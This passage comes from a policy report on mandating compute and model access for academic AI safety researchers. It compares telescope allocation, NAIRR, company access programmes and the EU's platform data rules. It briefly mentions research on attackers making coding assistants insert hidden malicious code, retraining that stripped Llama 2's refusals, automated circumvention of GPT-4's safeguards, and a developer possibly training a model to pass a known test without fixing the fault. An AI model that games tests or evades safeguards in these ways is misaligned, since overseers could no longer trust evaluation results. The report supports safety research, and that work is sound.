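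R1 universities employ many of the people who need supercomputers, so the figures also don't prove that reviewers favoured them. On these numbers, the average R1 user received only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere, so time was concentrated at R1 universities mostly because more of the users worked there. A less well-known college may have nobody to tell its staff that the programme exists or help them install their software, which a shorter form does not solve.

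### Hubble's review without names

Peer review may also favour applicants whose names the reviewers recognise. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates time on the Hubble telescope, tested a remedy in 2018. Neill Reid, an astronomer there, had found that proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women in each of 11 annual rounds. Chance could explain the gap in any single year, but was unlikely to explain it in all 11. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of all proposals succeeded in those years.

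The institute first made applicants' names less prominent on the proposals, which had little effect, and then removed them. Applicants had to describe earlier work without revealing that it was their own, and an observer in each panel stopped any discussion of who might have written a proposal. The panel saw a separate statement of a team's expertise only after it had finished its ranking, and used it to check that the team could do the work.

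In the first anonymous round, women won time for 12 of the 138 proposals they led (8.7%), and men won time for 28 of 351 (8.0%). Success rates were much lower than in earlier years for everyone, so only the gap between men and women is informative. That gap amounts to one proposal, since women would have won time for 11 at the men's rate.

One round with no comparison group can't show that anonymity closed the gap. Better evidence comes from Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk, who analysed more than 15,000 Hubble proposals from 16 rounds and found that women's disadvantage shrank once reviewers could no longer see names. The share of awards going to people who had never led a Hubble project also rose. That result is probably more relevant to a compute mandate, because without anonymity a young group with a good idea for testing a model would compete against laboratories whose names reviewers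 recognise.

### The National AI Research Resource

In AI, the closest American counterpart to these facilities is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools machines, credits, data and software from government agencies and companies. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with support from other agencies and private partners. By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

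NAIRR projects vary widely. Of the five examples in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, three are a model that identifies farm pests, a system for planning cervical cancer treatment and a virtual world for testing whether AI can untie knots. The other two are closer to AI safety. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied whether an attacker could make coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared service for examining open-weight models, uses NAIRR's DeltaAI machine.

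#### What the companies gave

Companies pledged very different amounts to the pilot. NSF lists $30 million from Nvidia, including $24 million in computing time, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. That would cover fewer than two researchers for a year at the median OpenAI researcher's current rate of AI use. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. The cloud company Voltage Park later added one million H100 GPU-hours.

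At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the computing pledges from Nvidia, Microsoft and Voltage Park come to about 18.6 million GPU-hours, less than half of what the 1% duty in the earlier example would supply every year. The 18.6 million figure is probably too high, because companies tend to value credits at list price and researchers can spend some of them on storage or other services.

The companies' share of NAIRR's compute is harder to estimate. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a presentation on the application process, lists 1,360 GPUs of the H100's generation on federally funded machines, along with many older ones. Running constantly, the newer GPUs would provide about 12 million GPU-hours a year, but NAIRR shares them with other users. If NAIRR had received half of that time for two and a half years (a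 guess), the government would have supplied about 15 million GPU-hours, and companies would have supplied slightly more than half of the total. NSF does not appear to have published how much time either group delivered.

The National AI Research Resource pilot had little capacity from the start. Georgetown University's research centre CSET estimated that its initial machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, and most were available for only part of the year. In the first round, reviewers approved of 50 proposals but the pilot could support only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. By September 2025, the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause". Whether the credits had run out or the companies had decided to stop, researchers had no right to further access, which a mandate would give them.

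#### How companies take part in selection

NAIRR applicants can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time, and at least two reviewers assess each one in a roughly monthly round. They consider whether the team is ready, has the right experience and needs the resource. A matching committee then assigns the selected projects to particular machines or services and may change the amount they receive. Applicants hear within three months, and getting access takes another one to three weeks. Most projects have to finish within 12 months.

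Michael and Middelkoop explain that every organisation supplying resources has a representative on the matching committee. Companies therefore see proposals and help decide which ones receive their resources. The published process contains no evidence that a company has used this position to exclude a critic, but the process would make such an exclusion hard to detect. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can hide their proposals from the companies. This protects researchers who study open-weight models, but not those who need credits for a company's own model.

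Companies have more influence over Deep Partnerships. NAIRR introduced this track in August 2025 so that suppliers and researchers could work more closely. Microsoft planned to support up to three projects with as much as $3.5 million in credits each, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The company accepted proposals on any subject but was particularly interested in drugs, new materials and chip design. The finalists named in Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025) work on subjects such as cement, Alzheimer's disease and carbon capture. Some chip-design projects aim to make AI agents more trustworthy, which is different from testing whether Microsoft's models are dangerous.

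These projects are worthwhile, and a company that gives away $3.5 million can reasonably ask for work that interests it. But three such awards would be worth $10.5 million, ten times OpenAI's entire pledge for safety and related research. If companies could meet a compute mandate through such partnerships, most of the compute might go to science that uses their products.

#### How much of NAIRR goes to safety

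The instructions for the NAIRR Pilot's first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", which included testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret and ensuring that they follow safety rules. Health, the environment and other subjects came second. By September 2025, NAIRR listed six priorities. The first combined interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the other five covered subjects such as automation, simulation and workforce training.

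NSF posts the title and abstract of every NAIRR project but does not appear to have counted how many concern safety. The nearest estimate is for NSF's ordinary grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates, from a random sample of grants from 2018 to 2022, that 10% to 15% of NSF's AI funding went to trustworthy AI. If the same proportion held for the more than 800 research projects that NAIRR has supported, between 80 and 120 would be about trustworthy AI. The true figure could be quite different, since NAIRR's first call favoured such work much more than later ones did. "Trustworthy" also includes privacy and fairness, so the number of projects on deception or loss of control is presumably much smaller.

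#### The operations centre and the CREATE AI Act

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. It continued, and in September NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources.

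None of the $35 million will pay for chips that researchers can use. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which set the terms of the award, rules out buying or operating such hardware and running competitions to fund it. It also requires a user forum with an elected chair and board, while the companies have a separate forum. NSF will review the centre after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years. NAIRR will therefore have a more stable administration, but its supply of compute will still depend on agency budgets and voluntary gifts. The award behind ACCESS, which allocates some of the same machines, ends in 2027.

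The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. Jay Obernolte, who also introduced the FRONTIER Act, and the Democrat Don Beyer lead its House sponsors. The House science committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) showed no further action by early September. Two Democrats and two Republicans have introduced a Senate version, which would offer researchers computing power, data, places to test AI systems and "structured access to AI models", according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

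That phrase could eventually matter a great deal to safety researchers, but the bill does not require any developer to provide the access. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) notes that technology trade groups such as the Information Technology Industry Council endorse the bill, and the lack of a requirement may help explain why. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes.

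### Who should allocate mandated compute

Facility managers make the final choice of INCITE projects, which causes little trouble because they have no commercial stake in the results. An AI company in the same position could turn down a group that had embarrassed it and blame a shortage of chips. A mandate should therefore have independent reviewers rank the proposals and a body that the company doesn't control make the final decision.

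The company would still have to help with the technical check, because its engineers may be the only people who know whether a job will run on its machines or whether an experiment would expose confidential parameters. The law could limit them to those questions and require written reasons for any objection, and the independent body could overrule the objection. The company would not have to see the scientific proposal for a project that only needs ordinary GPU-hours. NAIRR already lets some applicants withhold their proposals from companies.

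A government agency, an obvious choice for the independent body, has interests too. Government Executive reported that from April 2025 NSF cancelled many existing grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes. Researchers could end up depending on an administration instead of a company. A nonprofit with several years of guaranteed funding would be safer, particularly if neither the government nor the companies could appoint most of its board.

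### Whether safety needs a reserved share

NAIRR's experience suggests that safety research can lose its priority when compute is open to every field. Safety was the main theme of the first call, but about 18 months later it was only part of one of six themes, with no change in the law. Because officials can change the priorities for each call, those priorities give weak protection to research that takes years.

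A mandate could reserve computing time for safety research, much as INCITE's early-career track does for early-career researchers. If it supplied 40 million GPU-hours a year and set aside 10% for safety, the 4 million hours would support 50 projects of 80,000 hours each. Safety proposals would have to meet the same scientific standard as others but would not compete directly with fields such as cancer research. If too few met that standard, the remaining hours could return to the general pool.

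Reviewers would then have to decide what counts as safety, and applicants would have a reason to stretch the term, as companies do when they report their own safety spending. Reviewers could ask applicants to name the failure they intend to measure or reduce and explain how they would judge success. This would not settle every case, but it would exclude projects that only promise a more reliable chatbot.

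### How to test new models quickly

Annual calls for proposals are too slow for testing a newly released model, and even NAIRR's ordinary process could take three months. Open-weight models can catch up with a closed model in about that time, so by the time a tester got access, anyone might already be able to download a model with similar abilities.

NAIRR's faster start-up track awards up to three months on one resource within two weeks of a short online application. NAIRR modelled its process on the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, according to an NSF award abstract on FindGrants. The consortium brought companies, universities and government laboratories together in March 2020 and reviewed proposals within days. But it had a single urgent subject and suppliers who badly wanted the research to succeed, and a compute mandate would have neither.

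Astronomers know that stars will explode but not when, so observatories approve some proposals in advance and interrupt the telescope's schedule when a suitable supernova appears. A panel could similarly approve a research group's plan to test each company's next major model for deception, and settle the tests, the number of attempts and the budget in advance. The group would then start within days of a model's release. Advance approval would also make it harder for a company to object to a test because it expects bad results.

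The reserve would have to include credits or direct access to the new model as well as GPU-hours. Other researchers can't plan to use time held back for emergencies, so the reserve should stay small, and the body in charge should release it if no important model appears.

### How to keep peer review open to new groups

Reviewers of compute proposals have good reason to ask about experience, since a team that has never used a large machine may waste time on it. Michael and Middelkoop warn applicants that NAIRR reviewers commonly reject teams that can't show they have worked at a similar scale. Their example of an excellent request is one for 50,000 GPU-hours, based on the team's earlier training run of about 500 GPU-hours. A group that could not afford the first 500 would struggle to write such a proposal.

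*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* describes a cycle in which universities with more staff to write proposals win more awards, then use the awards to hire more staff and build better facilities. Small first awards, as in ACCESS, help break this cycle by letting newcomers collect their own evidence. Hubble's order of review would also help, because reviewers would consider experience only to decide whether a team can do the work.

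Anonymity would be harder to maintain in AI safety than in astronomy. AI safety is a small field, and a proposal that builds on unusual software or an unpublished result may reveal who wrote it. Anonymous review would still be worth trying for small and medium awards, where reviewers need to know less about the team's past work.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a telescope's operator, an AI company that provides compute may be the subject of the research. The Space Telescope Science Institute loses nothing if an astronomer finds that a galaxy is younger than expected, and its staff want her to succeed because discoveries justify the telescope's budget. An AI company may lose customers or face a regulator if a researcher finds that its model deceives people. The specialist that INCITE assigns to each project helps a physicist. If the company under examination supplied a safety researcher's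 specialist, he would learn what she suspected before she had finished testing it.

A company that reads a research proposal could also train its model to pass the planned test without fixing the underlying fault, a risk that doesn't arise when astronomers apply for telescope time. NAIRR posts every project's title and abstract, which is good practice for a public scheme but could give a developer early warning of a safety test. For tests of closed models, the allocating body would do better to publish the details after the researcher has collected her results.

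DOE's definition of a user facility is another obstacle because it excludes facilities that compete with a capability private companies already offer. Cloud companies sell GPU-hours to anyone who can pay, and if a government ordered them to give those hours away, they would have a stronger complaint than telescope makers ever had.

The comparison works much better for GPU-hours than for model access. When a university trains an open-weight model on a cloud company's chips, the company usually only supplies the hardware, and rules from INCITE or ACCESS could apply with few changes. An exception would be a university using Google's chips to study one of Google's own open-weight models. When researchers need a closed model, they are always studying the supplier's own product, and facility rules don't protect the research from a supplier that wants a particular result.

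## From an award of compute to finished research

After a fair panel awards her compute, a researcher still has to open an account, get her university's permission to use it, build and run her experiments, publish the results and find more compute before the award runs out. A project can stall at any of these stages. Programmes that give academics free AI access mostly count the awards they make, so they may never learn which projects stalled.

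### The programmes academics now rely on

Without a compute mandate, safety researchers depend on public facilities such as the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), on grants and on whatever companies choose to offer. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program give API credits, usually about $1,000. The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025 and found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI. But three of those four had published the parameters of their frontier models, which are more useful than $1,000 in API credits to researchers who study a model's internals.

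A few researchers get much more access. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says the company began giving selected safety researchers special access in 2022, before Claude was on sale. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had given employee-level access to a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Anthropic's standing programme excludes non-public models, so an academic who wants that kind of access has to negotiate it.

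The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a much larger scheme called the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with money from governments, philanthropies and companies, including £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 were shortlisted and 60 were funded, a success rate of about 7.5%. Total funding was £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, and OpenAI provided £5.6 million of it.

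| | OpenAI's programme | Anthropic's programme | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | Up to $1,000 in credits | About $1,000 in credits, sometimes more | £50,000 to £1 million, with compute credits where needed |
| Pays salaries | No | No | Yes |
| Duration | 12 months, no extension | Not stated | Depends on the project |
| Help with the research | None offered | None offered | An alignment researcher as sponsor |
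| Next chance to apply | Reviews every three months | Not stated | No similar round likely in 2026 |

The Alignment Project offers compute as one part of a package of support. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor, who does not sit on the judging panel. Many of the funded projects are in fields such as economics and learning theory, where researchers may need few or no GPUs. Economists at Yale and MIT, for example, are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, while physicists at Stanford will test a new training method "at meaningful scale".

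AI developers and philanthropies founded the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto and the University of Illinois among the recipients. The Illinois grant is for tests of AI agents' hacking abilities.

### Opening the account

Minor administrative requirements can delay an award. OpenAI checks that an applicant and her institution are genuine before it issues credits. If her account is on the lowest tier, she also has to register a payment card before she can ask for a higher rate limit. OpenAI deducts her usage from the credits and only places a temporary $5 hold on the card, but a student without a suitable card would need to use someone else's.

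The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that runs a free GPU cluster for safety researchers, opens accounts only through the professor or other principal investigator who leads a project. Its *Getting Started* guide then instructs users to log in from a command line and submit their jobs to a scheduler. This is routine for a computer science student, but an economist or psychologist with a good idea about alignment may never have done it.

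Grants can cause cash-flow problems. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A large university can pay a postdoctoral researcher while it waits for the money, but a small nonprofit may struggle to.

### Getting the university's permission

A company can award a researcher access that her university does not yet allow her to use. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist, calls the distance between the award and authorized use the "authorization gap". Her study combines a survey of access programmes with the story of one award.

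For the survey, Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026. She included the ten that offered frontier models or compute meant for AI, were aimed at academic or nonprofit researchers, published their terms, and were accepting applications or planned to reopen. AI companies ran six, universities or groups of universities ran three, and the last was NAIRR. Two separate AI-assisted passes then coded each programme on ten points, such as who could apply and how long access lasted.

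Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements, meaning steps that the rules did not list as conditions and that a researcher could not complete alone. Both passes found only three in all ten programmes, and nine programmes stated at least one condition of eligibility. The terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award:

- Six programmes did not state how long access lasted.
- Seven reported no measure of use or results, although some counted awards.
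- Between five and seven, depending on the pass, did not state who was responsible for how people used the access.
- Eight or nine did not establish a clear route from the award to the intended use without further action by the institution.

The last of these figures combines confirmed problems with possible and unclear ones. One pass confirmed a problem at a single programme, and the other confirmed none. The two passes gave the same answer for only five of the ten programmes. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.275, compared with 1 for duration. The survey is therefore good evidence that these programmes often don't state how long access lasts, but weak evidence that universities are blocking awards.

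The count of seven programmes without a measure of use or results is, if anything, too low. It excludes OpenAI's free ChatGPT accounts for academics because the company publishes general figures on how people use ChatGPT in science, but those figures don't cover the recipients specifically. If OpenAI's programme is added to the count, only the University of Toronto's credit award and the Connecticut AI Alliance's computing programme have such a measure.

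Lavinda followed her own award, a workspace for 25 people under Anthropic's plan for scientific teams. Under university policy, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data, and what approval they would need. The system sent an automated ticket, but eighteen days later she had received no decision, no request for documents and no indication of who would decide. The university had still not replied when she published.

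This shows that the gap can occur, but a single case that the author chose from her own experience cannot show how often. The request date also comes from her account, and the university may have been reviewing the request without telling her. Eighteen days is also not long for university administration. It would use up about 5% of a 12-month award, compared with a quarter for a three-month review.

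Universities have to check things such as the supplier's terms, the data involved and whether students may take part. Student participation will come up more often as companies give access to groups. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that each selected academic can invite four collaborators from the same institution. A university that already has a contract with the supplier and a named person in charge of AI approvals may settle this quickly. At a college with neither, the first researcher to win an award has to find out who can approve it while her credits are running out. A university can publish its routes in advance, as the University of Maryland does, including the cases where it offers no central support.

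Lavinda proposes that access programmes record five things: the share of awards that reach a first substantive use, how long this takes, whether the institution has cleared the work, whether the work is still active after a fixed period such as 90 days, and who is responsible for added users and data restrictions. These records would be easy to collect and would show whether researchers were using their awards, but not the quality of the research.

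A compute mandate could itself close part of the gap. It could start the award period when a researcher first uses her allocation, and set standard terms for every supplier so that each university would have to review them only once.

### Building and running the experiments

A researcher with a working account still needs someone who can make the experiment run. For a large model, this means spreading the work across many chips, saving progress in case a machine fails and finding out why a job has crashed. The Center for AI Safety has a dedicated support team for its cluster. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, paid a separate organisation, Hofvarpnir Studios, to create and maintain a cluster for a laboratory at Berkeley. Most university groups have neither a support team nor an outside organisation to do this work, so it falls to a doctoral student.

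Coding agents can now do some of this engineering, so credits can partly make up for missing staff. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay by Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026), cites an OpenAI figure that the company's agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Chen and colleagues' agents each cost $4 an hour. At that rate, a $1,000 award would pay for one agent to run continuously for about ten days, though someone would still have to check its work.

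Experiments often need more compute than the researcher asked for. OpenAI does not add credits to an existing award, so she has to submit a new application describing her progress and wait for the next quarterly review. If she is testing a commercial model, the company may have replaced it by then, and she may have to repeat the first half of the study on the new version.

A conference or journal may ask for extra experiments several months after a researcher submits her paper, when 12-month credits may have expired. A mandate could address this by keeping perhaps a tenth of each allocation available for a year after the main work ends. Suppliers may also try to influence what researchers publish, and more compute would not prevent that.

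### What free compute has produced

The Center for AI Safety's cluster is the best test so far of whether free compute leads to safety research. It opened in February 2023 with 256 A100 GPUs. By that November, about 200 people had used it for 63 projects and produced 32 papers (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023)). By the end of 2024, the totals were about 350 researchers and 109 papers, with more than 4,000 citations (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024)).

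The cluster was also fairly cheap. The Center's tax filing for 2023, as summarised in Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, reports a programme cost of $2.8 million and 36 papers published or under review. That is about $44,000 per project and $78,000 per paper. If the chips ran constantly from the start of February, they cost less than $1.40 per GPU-hour.

In 2024 the same chips could have supplied at most 2.25 million GPU-hours, or about 29,000 for each of that year's 77 papers. The 1% duty in the earlier example would set aside 4 million GPU-hours a year for safety, which would support nearly 140 papers at this rate if there were enough researchers to write them.

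Some of these papers would have appeared without the cluster. In the Center's 2023 user survey, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would have been impossible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly accelerated their work. If the same proportions held for papers, 22 of the first 32 would have been smaller or would not have existed, and the other ten would have come out later.

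Those proportions are probably too favourable to the cluster. People who receive free compute have a reason to call it essential, and the Center did not report how many laboratories replied. A project that was impossible "in its current scope" might also have gone ahead with a smaller model and reached much the same conclusion.

Some of the research listed on the Center for AI Safety's cluster page might have been done without the cluster. One paper showed that Meta's Llama 2 refused almost no harmful requests after retraining that cost a few hundred dollars. A university group could probably have paid for that experiment itself, although the published cost may leave out failed attempts. The list also includes work that the Center counts as its own research, such as an automated way to get around the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. The Center would presumably have found compute for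 its own staff elsewhere. Many of the outside users were professors at well-known universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and ETH Zurich, who had a better chance than most of finding another source.

There is even less evidence about other programmes. In two passes, Lavinda found no measure of results at NAIRR. The Alignment Project requires a final evaluation report from every recipient, but it announced its first awards only in February 2026.

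A better test would compare researchers who received compute with similar ones who did not. NAIRR's first round could provide such a comparison, because it turned away 15 proposals that reviewers had approved. Someone could still count what those teams later published, although reviewers may have ranked them below the teams that received compute. The Alignment Project could do the same with the 41 proposals it shortlisted but did not fund, though that comparison would measure the effect of the whole package, including salaries and sponsors.

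### A sample project budget

Compute makes up less than half the cost of a typical safety project. The budgets below cover one year of work by the same small university team on three experiments. The first is a questionnaire-style test of chatbots. The second uses nine GPUs all year (80,000 GPU-hours), the share each project received in the example of a 1% duty. The third trains twenty versions of a model with about 7 billion parameters from scratch.

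| Cost for one year | Chatbot tests | Nine GPUs | Twenty training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher | $280,000 | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Half-time research engineer | $96,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Travel, publication and equipment | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| University overheads | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| GPU-hours at $2.50 | $0 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
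| API credits | $10,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$610,000** | **$840,000** | **$1,440,000** |
| **Share that is compute** | **2%** | **29%** | **58%** |

The engineer's pay is half the $192,000 that the Center for AI Safety paid a research engineer, according to Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which covers the 2024 filing year. The other staff costs are illustrative, as is the 50% overhead rate on everything except compute. Universities charge overheads for buildings and administration, and the rates vary widely.

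If a mandate supplied all the compute, each team would still have to raise $600,000. The first team would benefit very little, while the third would benefit most because few grants would cover $800,000 of GPU time.

The balance appears similar for the Alignment Project. Its £5 million in Amazon credits would come to about £83,000 for each of the 60 projects if split equally, compared with average funding of £450,000. Compute would be about 19% of the support if the £27 million total includes the credits, or about 16% if it does not. Later partners may have added more.

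Independent evaluators also have large costs besides compute. Even with free credits from AI companies, METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Contributions made up 99.7% of its revenue that year.

These shares would change if academics used AI agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. The median researcher there uses $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the sample team's three and a half researchers would use $2.1 million, raising the nine-GPU project's total to $2.9 million and compute's share to 79%. A mandate that included generous API credits could therefore be worth much more than the team's salaries, provided that the agents' work was worth its list price.

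### Losing people to industry

A group can lose the people it needs to use its compute. Frazier and Chandar, who work at the University of Texas and Stanford, describe friends and colleagues leaving both universities for AI companies. Their account is anecdotal and does not establish how many safety researchers universities are losing or whether the rate is rising.

The essay also suggests why compute might help universities keep some of them. Company researchers have far more computing power and work with models that are months ahead of those on public sale. An academic tempted by the experiments she could run at a company might stay if she could run them at a university. A mandate that supplied only GPU-hours would not raise university pay, so it probably would not keep academics who are tempted by the salary.

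Companies also compete for people at the start of their careers. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives engineers and researchers funding and a mentor to work on safety questions the company considers important. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. They were presumably strong candidates already, so some might have published without the programme. Still, the combination of money, supervision and a defined project seems to work well, whereas compute credits provide only the means to run experiments.

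University groups need a way to keep skilled staff between projects. If an engineer's contract ends with one grant and the next grant starts six months later, she will probably have taken another job. Her replacement then has to learn how the group's software works before anyone can use the new allocation. A levy could pay for permanent research engineers shared by several groups.

### Renewing the award

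Free compute can become unavailable even when researchers are using it well. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) closed its general application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, which cited limited capacity. According to the cluster's main page that year, new outside users needed an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The cluster was probably still running in July 2026, since its user guide was still online.

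A nonprofit can give away compute only while others fund it, and the Center has had to find new funders. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy's departure may be unrelated to the later restrictions, since the grant was for general support and the cluster's most productive year came afterwards.

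Public programmes change their plans as well. When the UK AI Security Institute announced its first Alignment Project awards in February 2026, it promised that the next round would open that summer. Its *Our priority research areas* repeated the date in March. By August, the institute's page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. A group that had planned to hire a researcher with money from the summer round would have needed other funding.

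A few groups have much better support. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.59 million over three years to help Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley buy compute for safety research, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2025). The earlier grant for the cluster that Hofvarpnir Studios built gave the same laboratory $1.44 million over another three years. The two grants cover six years, longer than many doctorates. The newer one is worth about $860,000 a year, enough for 345,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, or more than four times what each project would receive in the example of a 1% duty. A mandate would add little to what this laboratory already has, but a student in a group without such a funder could plan most of a doctorate around a three-year allocation of even 80,000 GPU-hours a year.

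## What researchers gained when law opened online platforms

No country has tried a compute mandate, so the best evidence of how one might work comes from another industry. The EU's Digital Services Act, which became law in October 2022, requires the largest online platforms to give data to outside researchers, including those whose findings may embarrass the platforms. Four years later, some researchers have obtained public posts under the Act, but nobody appears to have received the non-public data it also covers.

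### Voluntary access before the Act

Researchers used to rely on whatever data the platforms chose to share. The most ambitious voluntary scheme was Social Science One, which two American academics, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, founded in 2018 with Facebook's cooperation. Academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them and Facebook would supply the data.

Facebook spent so long on privacy protections that the funders threatened to leave in 2019. It released the main dataset, which covered the links people shared, in February 2020. The following year an Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, noticed that the dataset didn't match other figures from Facebook. The company admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those with no clear political leaning. This cast doubt on studies of American politics that had used the data. The academics had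 chosen their projects independently, but they found the error only because Facebook happened to have published other figures they could compare with the dataset.

Other free sources disappeared. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X's "Enterprise" access costs around $42,000 a month (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025, *Regulating pressing systemic risks*). In Britain, where the EU's Act does not apply, a taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

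### The two routes in Article 40

Article 40 of the Act covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Researchers can use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU and what the platforms do about them. The Act defines these risks broadly, to include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children.

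| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
| Example | Posts that anyone can see | Posts that users reported, or results of a platform's internal tests |
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
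| In operation since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Researchers on both routes must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request no more data than they need, according to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025).

A platform has a conflict of interest when it decides who may study it. The non-public route gives that decision to a regulator, much as a compute mandate could give it to a body that AI companies don't control. This route's record is therefore the more useful guide to how such a body might perform.

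### From application to delivery

A researcher who wants non-public data applies through an online portal. Each EU country has a regulator for the Act, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and she can apply to the one in her own country or the one in the platform's home country. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, her own country's regulator can only give an initial assessment and forward the application. The regulator in the platform's home country makes the decision, and for most of the platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

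That regulator then decides whether she qualifies as a "vetted researcher". She has to prove her affiliation, independence and ability to protect the data, justify each type of data and time period, and commit to publishing her results free of charge. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, on the application requirements, which include a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and compliance with two international security standards. She has to apply separately for each platform she wants to study.

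The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) gives a researcher 14 days to request a review if the Irish regulator refuses her. This is better than Measure 3.5 of the EU's AI Code, which gives rejected evaluators no appeal.

If the regulator approves a researcher, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a legal demand that specifies the data and how the platform must provide it. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the purpose of the research, and the regulator has 15 days to accept or reject the suggestion.

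A platform that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may have to challenge the request in the Irish appeal system, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The two sides may also go through mediation. The researcher receives the data after they sign agreements on how she may use it, and she can lose access if she breaks the terms.

Vetting can take 80 working days, or about 16 weeks. The two 15-day periods would bring the process to nearly five months, even without an appeal, mediation or a dispute over the contract.

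### Results of the first applications

Halil and colleagues tested the non-public route before it was fully in place. Between March and June 2024, they asked the regulator in each of the 27 member states for data on how platforms deal with illegal content, including the median time a platform takes to moderate it. Six requests concerned platforms with a base in the regulator's country, such as YouTube in Ireland and Zalando in Germany. The other 21 concerned Wikipedia, which had no EU base at the time.

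None of the requests produced meaningful data. Regulators repeatedly delayed the process, and one would accept only requests written in its national language. The study shows how unprepared the regulators were when the Act became fully applicable in February 2024, but it isn't a fair test of the finished procedure, because the European Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules.

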